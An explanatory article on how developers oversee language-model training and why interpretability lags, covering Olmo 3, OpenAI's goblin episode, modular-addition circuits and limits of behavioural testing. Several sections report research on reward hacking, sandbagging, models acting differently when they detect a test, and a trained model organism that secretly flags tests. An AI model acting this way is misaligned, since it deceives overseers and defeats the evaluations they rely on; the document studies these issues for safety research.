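# Human oversight of AI development and the interpretability of AI models

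## What developers control and what they can see

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. Engineers obtain these numbers by training the program, which means running it on a great deal of text, measuring its errors, and letting an algorithm adjust the numbers to reduce the errors. Human oversight of AI development is the work of monitoring the training, judging the results, and changing the procedure before and between releases. Interpretability is the degree to which people can explain and predict what a model does from what happens inside it, and also the name of the research field that pursues this. Oversight has mostly not made models interpretable, even though the people who run the training can record everything about it, partly because the numbers were set by an algorithm and not written by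 a person.

### How developers make a language model

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then transforms these lists. Each layer combines them with its own numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every input, while the weights stay fixed. The top of the stack outputs a probability for every token that could follow. To write a sentence, the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

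Most companies keep the details of training to themselves, but the Allen Institute for AI has published a nearly complete record for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion weights. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe every stage. The longest is pretraining, on trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. At each position in a text the model gives some probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training software computes a loss from it:

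loss = −log p(actual next token, given the tokens before it)

A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The software averages this over a large batch of text and then computes the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight then takes a small step the other way:

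new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. For the larger Olmo 3 model it peaked at 0.0006, so by this rule a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 would become 0.4988. (Optimisers used in practice rescale the gradient first, but the principle is the same.) Pretraining used about 8 million tokens per batch and 5.5 trillion tokens in all, so it took well over half a million such updates, each to 32 billion weights.

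Every so often the software saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A checkpoint is a working model, so people can test it, compare it with an earlier one, or resume training from it.

After pretraining, the Olmo team trained the model on 100 billion more tokens, rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then on long documents. This produced a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, which for Olmo had three steps, turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers, using the same loss as pretraining. Direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of copying examples, a program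 or another model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is called the reward, and the same update rule applies with minus the expected reward in place of the loss.

Post-training took roughly 9 of the 56 days needed to train the first 32-billion-weight reasoning model. Its share of the computing is small, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

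### What people choose and what training computes

Developers choose the data, the objective (what counts as loss or reward), the architecture (how many layers there are, how they connect and how much of the preceding text each can use), the optimiser's settings and when to stop training. The Olmo team planned to pretrain the larger model for one full pass over 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. They ran the next stage twice in parallel, merged the results and used test scores to choose the final checkpoints. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates side by side. Ettinger and colleagues explain that post-training takes many attempts because the theory is less developed and the team has to find good settings by experiment. After the first release, they continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, which produced a better model.

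People oversaw this process carefully. They measured, compared and decided at every stage, and none of their decisions required knowing what any single weight does.

The update rule produces the weights. In a sense the human choices fix them completely, since a team with the same data, code and random seed could in principle repeat the arithmetic and get the same 32 billion numbers. But doing so would not help the team understand what those numbers do. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

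Even developers with full access to their models report that they cannot explain the models' outputs in detail. Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and holds all their weights. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and puts up the trellis but cannot predict the plant's exact shape. When a model summarises a financial document, he writes, its makers cannot say precisely why it used certain words rather than others. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training. They do not have to understand the mechanisms it produces, meaning the internal steps from input to output, and in almost all cases they do not.

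### Access without explanation

Oversight, transparency and interpretability are often confused. Oversight means people watching, judging and intervening. Transparency is access to information about a model, such as its weights, training data, records and outputs. Interpretability is the ability to explain what happens inside the model. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) distinguishes transparency from interpretability in much the same way, and uses a separate term, explainability, for human-readable justifications of an output. Such a justification can read well and still misdescribe what happened inside the model.

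Each of the three can exist without the others. A company's safety board can exercise oversight with little access by blocking a release based on test scores alone. A student who downloads the Olmo files has more access than most regulators will get, but no say in how the Allen Institute trains its next model.

The Olmo release is nearly as transparent as a model release can be, with its data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints all public. Researchers still have to run experiments to learn what the training did. *Represented but misread* (2026), for example, studied how post-training changes the way models use what they represent internally. It included Olmo models because their training data are known and checkpoints exist after each stage, which let the researchers follow the change step by step.

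Sharkey and colleagues propose that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. This is a demanding standard, and having the network's weights is far from enough to meet it.

Developers can control how a model is trained without knowing why it behaves as it does, as one minor case shows. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to count that too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody at OpenAI knew why, even though the company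 held the weights, the training data and the reward signals.

OpenAI found an explanation months later, after the habit had grown worse in GPT-5.4. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and one of them, called "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Staff compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained the creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked. The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, goblins became more frequent in samples without the Nerdy prompt at nearly the same relative rate as in samples with it. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward favoured a playful style, some of the playful outputs contained goblins, and such outputs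 were then used as examples in later fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for the next model, GPT-5.5, did find many goblins and gremlins.

The evidence about the reward is direct. The evidence for the spread is weaker, because it rests on two rates that rose together, and OpenAI describes no repeat of the training with only that reward removed. If the whole account is right, it links a training decision to a habit in the output, and OpenAI could act on that cause. But it does not identify which activations carry the habit, or how a reward that applied under one prompt changed the computation under every other prompt.

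The same episode shows the difference between overseeing a system's development and overseeing the finished system in use. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the data, which changes the resulting weights. GPT-5.5 had already started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI relied instead on a written instruction that its coding tool, Codex, supplies to the model with each request, which left the weights unchanged. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

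Developers normally rely on oversight of both development and deployment. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes layering safeguards across training, deployment and monitoring after deployment, so that one failure does less damage. What developers learn from deployment can also inform development, as it did when ordinary ChatGPT traffic led developers to the Nerdy personality. Only oversight of development can change what the model has learned, though, and much of it relies on tests before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

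### Three routes to a model people can understand

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes behavioural science, which aims to understand and control what an AI does, from transparency tools, which target its internal cognition. The goblin investigation is an example of behavioural science. More behavioural data alone is not enough to understand an AI's internal cognition, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

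Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an early and influential list of ways to make models interpretable, or "transparent" in his terms. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he worried about a model that behaves well on every input its testers can construct but badly on one they cannot. For example, a model might misbehave only when it encounters the prime factors of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody has managed to factor. Testers cannot write that input, but a model could easily recognise it by multiplying the factors together. Someone therefore has to look inside the model, and Hubinger saw three ways to make that possible. People can inspect the trained model, reward it during training for being understandable, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand from the start. He thought some combination of all three would probably be necessary.

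*Transparency Trichotomy*, a later essay, describes the drawbacks of each approach. Inspection doesn't interfere with training, but it relies on human judgement. Researchers who studied the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, judged 28 of its 64 features to be filters of one well-known type, and larger models require more of this work. Rewarding understandability in training requires a formula for it, and the optimiser will improve the score whether or not the model becomes clearer. An architecture that is easy to read when small can stop being easy to read as it grows, as a decision tree does when it goes from five variables to five million. A component's label also guarantees little about what it does. The game-playing system MuZero has a component called a value network, but nothing in its training ensures that it computes only the value of a position.

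A reader of the essay objected to all three routes on the grounds that nobody knows what "understanding a model" means precisely enough to rule out bad behaviour, so nobody knows what to inspect for, reward or build in. The reply conceded most of this and added only that the choice of route affects which kind of understanding to look for. The objection is now somewhat weaker because researchers can at least test prediction and control, but it still applies because no one can test a prediction on every input.

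Hubinger refined this point in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022). It is much easier to find out what one component does than whether some property exists anywhere in the model, and he observed that most work so far had addressed the easier question. By then he also doubted that architecture alone would be enough.

Besides the three routes, which concern the model itself, the same essay names a separate goal, training process transparency. This means understanding when and why particular features of a model emerge during training. Hubinger's example is the "induction bump", a sudden change in the training of language models that marks the formation of induction heads. These are components that complete a repeated pattern: if "A B" appeared earlier in the text and "A" appears again, they supply "B". A chart of the loss shows only that something changed, while the account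 in terms of induction heads identifies which part formed and what it does. Hubinger was clear that pursuing this goal does not avoid the hard work, since people cannot understand how a model changes unless they can understand it at one or more points in training.

He wanted it because it would give developers feedback. If they could see how a change in training alters the internal structure, they could correct their mistakes as they went. Otherwise they would have to get the structure right on the first try, and he was very sceptical that people get much of anything right that way. Developers already get plenty of other feedback, from loss curves, test scores, user complaints and repeated runs. It is still an open question which of these forms of oversight produce understanding, and whether people come to understand the model's behaviour, its training or its mechanism.

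## Why the same behaviour can come from different mechanisms

A perfect test score may not be enough to determine what a network computes. Two networks small enough to check by hand illustrate this. Both take two numbers, x1 and x2, and use relu, a common function in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

Network A = relu(x1 + x2) − 2·relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

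Network B = relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x2 − x1)

The task is to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. The networks agree on all four cases, and disagree on a fifth input that lies outside the task:

| x1, x2 | relu values in A | Output of A | relu values in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
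| 1, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Network A computes its output from the sum of the inputs, and network B from the distance between them. On the square whose corners are the four binary inputs, the outputs match along the entire border (when x2 = 0, for instance, both equal x1), but A's output is higher at every point inside. A tester who checked a million points on the border would therefore miss the difference, which checking a single point inside would reveal.

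Two networks that agree on a finite test set can therefore differ on other inputs, and even networks that agree on every input can use different mechanisms. For example, a network C that computes 2·relu(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2 gives the same output as B for every pair of numbers, but it has one relu where B has two. Editing the networks can reveal this difference. With relu(x1 − x2) removed from both, B gives 0 at (1, 0) and C gives −1.

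Anyone who can read the hidden values can tell A from B without trying new inputs. At (1, 1), the ReLUs in A output 2 and 1, while both ReLUs in B output 0.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that people worry in practice that one model reasons soundly while another with the same score relies on a shortcut. One of their examples is natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Popular datasets for this task let models predict the right answer even when they saw only one of the two sentences. Ordinary scores on those datasets could not reveal the shortcut. Researchers exposed it by withholding a sentence, which is also a behavioural test, but they had to think of that test first.

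### Two ways to add on a clock

Training can also produce different mechanisms for the same task. The best-known example is addition that wraps round like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to do this addition with 59 numbers instead of 12. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible sums, so anyone can test them all.

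The networks that Zhong and colleagues analysed most closely place each number on a circle, with a at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/59 and the whole number k sets the spacing. The networks then use these points in different ways. An earlier team had found networks that add the angles of a and b, much as a clock hand moves on by three hours, and Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the coordinates of a by those of b, which can be done by attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions.

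When they held attention constant, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call Pizza. It averages the two points, and the midpoint always falls on a line through the centre of the circle whose direction depends only on a + b. The network therefore has to work out which line the midpoint is nearest to, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it lies in. That requires absolute values, which relus can easily compute, as they do in network B for the distance between its inputs.

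On a single circle, the algorithms give a candidate answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest at the correct sum, but the Pizza score has an extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. The network uses several circles with different spacings to compensate. Zhong and colleagues found that the Pizza network was 32.8% accurate when they left it only one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. The Clock network was 100% accurate with three.

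The scores behind the answers distinguish these networks even when both answer correctly, because the Pizza network's score for the correct sum depends on a − b. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. Scores are also outputs, so more detailed behavioural data helped here, but the researchers needed the two formulas to interpret the pattern, and those formulas were based on circles they had found inside the networks. Small changes in a network's width or in the strength of its attention switched it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others used neither algorithm.

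Whether Clock and Pizza are different mechanisms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compared networks of both kinds and concluded that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical way to recover a number from its remainders. Each cluster of neurons responds to numbers at roughly even intervals (about every fourth number, in one cluster of a Pizza network), and several clusters together identify the answer. On this account, the networks share a general algorithm but carry it out in different steps. Knowing the general algorithm is enough to explain why both get the sums right, but predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing its specific steps.

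### What a clean test record establishes

Testing does establish something definite. Suppose a model fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs. The chance that n independent tests turn up no failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

With no failures in 3,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 3,000 tests would have no failures. A service that handles a million requests a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

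The bound also holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests, and only if the tests are independent. Three thousand rewordings of one prompt are not independent tests. Three thousand random draws from the corners of the square would show that networks A and B rarely or never differ at the corners, but would not test the interior, where they differ everywhere.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) simulates a more lifelike version, in which an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping into lava. Blue guardrails always line the bridge in the test layouts but are there only half the time in deployment, while the lava behaves the same. One agent avoids lava regardless. Another keeps to the safe path when it detects many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the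 second 0.008%. In deployment, the rates were 0.024% and 48.4%. The tests had estimated the failure rate very precisely, but only for layouts with guardrails. Santos-Grueiro wrote the shortcut into the agent by hand, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't indicate how often training produces such an agent.

### When a model can tell a test from real use

The guardrails stand for anything that distinguishes testing from ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect such signs. This ability is a problem for testers when the model behaves differently because of the signs. A learned association between a style of prompt and a style of answer is enough to cause this, without anything like suspicion.

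Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second language model search a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. Such remarks are rare among open models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 outputs from each of six models on prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, and at most 0.2% stated it clearly.

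A model can distinguish tests from real use without writing that down, so a low count of unprompted mentions of testing is hard to interpret. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two of Anthropic's models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet the rate at which the models mentioned testing unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, which on its own would have suggested that awareness was declining. Asking directly, however, may prompt a judgement that played no part in the model's original answer.

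It is also unclear how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review studies with differing results. In one, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often a model took covert actions. In another, the same kind of edit had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

Donnelly and colleagues studied models' unstated awareness of being tested by building a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can try out detection methods on it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on about 164,000 invented documents describing a fictional family of models that print the sign § whenever they judge a prompt to be a test. Further training removed talk of testing from the model's reasoning but kept the sign in its answers. The researchers then used the sign to label each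 conversation.

With a system prompt that identified it as one of the fictional models, the organism printed the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on 14.8% of real user conversations. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in safety testing, the rate was 5.0%, but it rose to 94.3% with an explicit statement in the prompt that this was an evaluation. The organism therefore reacts mostly to things that look like exam questions, which makes its label narrow.

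Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. They used ten probes (small classifiers that read one property from activations), 22 readouts that translate activations into vocabulary, and a model trained to answer questions about activations. None predicted the sign reliably, even in what the team calls an easy setting. The study tested only one organism made from one model, but its results mean that researchers cannot yet assume that examining a model's internals will make up for information missing from its outputs.

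### Two formal results on the limits of evaluation

Santos-Grueiro turned the worry about hidden differences into a theorem. A test programme covers a finite set of conversations. Let θ be a complete description of how a model behaves in every possible conversation, tested or not, and let z be any sign of testing that the model can pick up. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour only in the tested conversations.
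- A model's behaviour may depend on z.
- There are two descriptions, θ and θ′, that match in all the tested conversations and differ somewhere else.

No behavioural test in the programme can therefore distinguish θ from θ′. If two models give every reply with the same probability at every step of the tested conversations, they produce every transcript with the same probability, so no rule for judging transcripts can distinguish them.

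The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption that θ and θ′ exist. Networks A and B satisfy this assumption on the four binary inputs, and neither reacts to signs of testing, so the conclusion does not require evaluation awareness. Awareness does affect how useful more tests are. Testing A and B on random points from the square would quickly distinguish them, but if a model behaves well whenever z is present, more tests of the same recognisable kind will never show how it behaves when z is absent.

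A bound in the same paper is more constructive. Let I be the information that a model's input carries about whether it is in testing or in use, and let V be the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. Then

V ≤ √(2·I)

If the input carries no information about whether a model is being tested or used, its behaviour has to match in both cases. This gives developers a reason to make tests realistic, but the tests would have to be very hard to distinguish from use. When testing and use are equally likely, telling them apart perfectly takes about 0.69 nats (natural units of information). At 0.005 nats, under 1% of that, the bound still allows the rate of a behaviour to differ by ten percentage points. The information and the difference in behaviour are also both averages, so a trigger that appears in one conversation in a million, like the factors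 of RSA-2048 in Hubinger's example, barely changes either.

To show that language models can satisfy the theorem's assumptions, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a refusal label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and a compliance label when it announced deployment, and it did so every time on new requests. When he reworded the announcements, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials and no valid label in two thirds of them. Santos-Grueiro counts this as further uncertainty about what the model will do. It also helps testers somewhat, because varied prompts can expose a switch that depends on exact wording. He also argues that the ease of this training undermines the hope that learning favours simpler, unconditional behaviour. But the training data required the switch, so the experiment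 doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

The theorem is about whether a model will behave well in other situations. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) asks whether an evaluator can show that a model lacks an ability. He starts with the evaluator's own limits, since every evaluator treats some inputs as the same. He describes each party, evaluator or model, by the groups of inputs it cannot tell apart, and adds one axiom, that a party's output depends only on which group the input falls into.

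If no reply is acceptable for both of two inputs, a model must distinguish them to pass on both. A model that confused them would give both the same reply and fail on at least one. But a model that passes may also draw distinctions that the evaluator doesn't. It can still behave exactly like a model that draws only the evaluator's distinctions, so the evaluator sees no difference between the two models. Passing therefore sets no upper limit on what else a model can distinguish.

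Mahran's example has twenty worked solutions, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge reads only the final answer, and a model passes if it returns a solution with the same answer. A model that also follows the reasoning can hide this by always returning a valid solution, which makes its replies identical to those of a model that never looked at the reasoning. A model that misreads 8 as 3 fails, so a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment would flag this honest, weaker model and miss the concealing one. Adding a judge who reads the reasoning helps only partly, because the concealing model then fails on every flawed solution, just as a model that cannot follow reasoning would.

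Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume that the model is cooperating if it claims that the model lacks an ability. This is right within his assumptions, but they are idealised. He assumes that a model's replies are fixed, with no memory between tests, and that it either distinguishes two inputs completely or not at all. Even then, a model that confuses two inputs is guaranteed to fail only if the evaluator tests both. When Mahran writes that a model "can" imitate a weaker one, he means that a suitable rule for replying exists, and he says explicitly that computing it is a separate ability. An exact imitation would have to reproduce the weaker model's particular mistakes on every test. In the published attempts he cites, models were trained to imitate weaker ones only approximately, which leaves differences that an evaluator could find. A program that only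 copies its input back distinguishes every input, so drawing distinctions is also much less than having a skill.

His theory allows one way around the limit, which is to change the model. He cites experiments in which researchers added random noise to the weights of models instructed to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers still examined only the models' answers, but they needed access to the weights to add the noise.

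### How far behaviour alone could go

Both results concern what tests can prove, and they don't make behavioural evidence weak in practice. People rely every day on evidence that falls short of proof. Carlsmith, for example, is quite confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies here too, since someone could have behaved exactly as Bob has so far and still kill Carlsmith if given the chance. But the theorem takes no account of which possibilities are likely, and Carlsmith's confidence rests on a sense of how people's conduct carries over from one situation to another.

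Carlsmith thinks that a serious behavioural science of AI could build up this kind of knowledge quickly. Most of what people know about human psychology comes from behaviour, even though experiments on humans are slow, expensive and ethically constrained. Researchers can test an AI system on a vast range of safe inputs at computer speed. If it blackmails someone in one scenario, they can change one detail at a time to find out which ones matter, and repeat the tests after every change to the training. He imagines a button that developers could press after any change to see a summary of how the system behaves across all the inputs that are safe and available to test. For systems of roughly human ability, he finds it plausible that people could come to trust an AI more than a human to turn down a chance to take over the world. He adds that this would take an enormous effort, much of it by AI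 systems, and that the comparison with humans is not the standard that ultimately matters.

He also sees where the approach struggles. Some inputs are too dangerous to test because they would give the system a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm, so developers have to get its behaviour on them right without testing it first. Others are unavailable, such as a world in which someone has cured cancer. And if a system is behaving well to gain trust, its behaviour looks the same as a trustworthy system's.

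This is why Carlsmith wants transparency tools alongside behavioural science. He describes three kinds. The first is building agents out of components that exchange readable text, and the main example is the written reasoning of current models. The second is making the networks themselves less opaque. The third, which he calls by far the most speculative, is eventually replacing machine learning with something people understand from the outset. He expects the tools and the behavioural work to help each other. Researchers could change something inside a model, record how its behaviour shifts across thousands of inputs, and use the internal and behavioural data to build theories that predict what it will do in new situations.

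Looking inside a model has its own asymmetry, however. Mahran shows that if a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model represents them differently, but equal readings do not show that it represents them the same way unless the probe preserves everything in the representation. In Network B, for example, a researcher who reads only relu(x1 − x2) gets 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), although the network distinguishes these inputs through its other relu and outputs 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Likewise, the probes in the search for the § sign found no reliable signal, but that does not show that the activations contained none.

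Finding a neuron that is active during a behaviour does not establish what the neuron responds to. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that must choose a grammatical gender when translating "the doctor" into Spanish. One neuron becomes active whenever the model chooses the masculine form. If every doctor in the researchers' data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to the profession, which would make the model biased, or to the person being male, which would not. Researchers could not distinguish these explanations with more data of the same kind, but they could with a sentence about a man who is not a doctor.

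## What monitoring a training run reveals

A training run leaves a long record before anyone can test the finished model: the loss or reward at each step, checkpoints that people can test, and, in reinforcement learning, transcripts of what the model wrote and did. Developers use these records to decide whether to continue, change or stop the run.

### Loss and reward curves

A loss curve plots the average loss against the number of training steps. Developers usually also compute the loss on text that the model never trains on, so that memorised passages don't make it misleadingly low. Many report perplexity instead, which is e^loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

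OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives unusually concrete figures for models' loss on the company's internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. At about 0.76, a model began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct next token from about 37% to 47%.

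Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities, including mathematical ones, would appear at which loss. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He nevertheless wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Microsoft's AI chief objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Companies test on different data and split text into tokens differently.

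A bigger problem is that this loss measures only pretraining. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, although almost three years separate them. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and models that reason before answering. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. A limit on loss alone would therefore have done little to restrain that progress.

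In reinforcement learning, the equivalent record is the reward curve, which tracks the average score of the model's own answers. Developers can see from it whether training is still raising the score, and so whether more training is worth paying for, but not how the model earns the score. If the pass rate on programming tasks rises from 60% to 80%, the model may have learned to solve 20 more tasks in every hundred, or it may have found a way to get past a faulty checker without solving them, which researchers call reward hacking. The curve would be identical in both cases. ChatGPT's goblin habit would also have raised the reward curve.

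### Predicting the loss in advance

A loss value is more useful when developers know what to expect. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to small training runs, that predict the loss of a larger one. A simple version is

loss ≈ E + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing, E is the floor that would remain with unlimited computing, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate. Take some invented numbers. Small runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing end at losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.20. These fit a floor of 1.10, with the part above the floor halving at each tenfold increase, so a run with 1,000 units should end at 1.15. If it is heading for 1.19, the engineers have reason to look for a bug or bad data before they spend the rest of the budget.

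Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, call this a notable exception in a field that rarely predicts anything about a model before training it. Laboratories use such predictions to plan runs and catch problems early, and recent work has extended them to some benchmarks. But Biderman and colleagues also warn that people can fit a curve to past runs without knowing what drives it. In the invented example, neither A nor α shows what the model learns as its loss falls from 1.20 to 1.15. Real data adds the difficulty that nobody knows where the floor lies, as Pachocki notes. He expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger gains in ability.

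### Sudden gains under a smooth curve

A smooth loss curve may mean that a model is improving gradually at everything, or it may be the sum of many abrupt improvements. If a model learns a hundred skills at different times, and each one cuts the loss by 0.01 within a few steps, the total loss will fall gradually.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such hidden jumps in a small transformer with 9 million weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps to add pairs of three-digit numbers and measured its loss every 20 steps on 1,250 held-out sums, which have 5,000 output digits in total. Some of those digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right, which is a separate skill from adding the two digits in the same column.

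First they grouped the output digits by the shape of their individual loss curves. This largely sorted them by position (thousands, hundreds and so on) but did not isolate carrying. The reason is that one digit can depend on several skills, and its loss curve mixes them. So they also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights had moved:

change in loss on example x from direction b ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

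Suppose the weights move 0.01 along each of two directions, and the loss on one example has a slope of −2 along the first and +1 along the second. The first movement lowers the loss by 0.02 and the second raises it by 0.01. An ordinary loss curve shows only the net fall of 0.01. Kangaslahti and colleagues used the 50 directions along which the loss curved most sharply, and corrected for that curvature. They then regrouped the digits separately for each direction.

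| Basis for grouping the digits | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in loss on each digit | 52.4% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by chosen direction | 97.3% | 35.5% |

A "hidden" breakthrough here is one that begins after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened out. To find carrying, the researchers therefore had to split the loss by direction as well as by example.

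They repeated the exercise with a model with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. For instance, one group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

The arithmetic result is convincing about carrying, but less so about how abrupt the learning was. The formula for a breakthrough finds the sharpest bend in a curve, however slight, so the 35.5% counts groups whose sharpest bend came late. The researchers also knew to check for carrying, whereas a developer looking for an unknown skill wouldn't know what to check for. The method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of computing power, so it can't easily be applied to a frontier model. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that it could inform the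 choice of data or learning rate, because earlier studies found that noisy data or a change of optimiser during an abrupt transition can do lasting damage.

### Scores at checkpoints

Developers can also run a saved checkpoint through a fixed set of tests, as the Olmo team did to choose its final models. Testing successive checkpoints shows between which two an ability changed. On a test of 400 questions, however, a score of 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400), or 2 percentage points, so a dip of two or three points from one checkpoint to the next may be chance.

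Knowing when a behaviour appears in training can be useful even if no one knows why it appears. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a model's intermediate checkpoints are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, fully trained models are. A team that sees a model begin to memorise sensitive text can change the training data before the model has fully memorised it.

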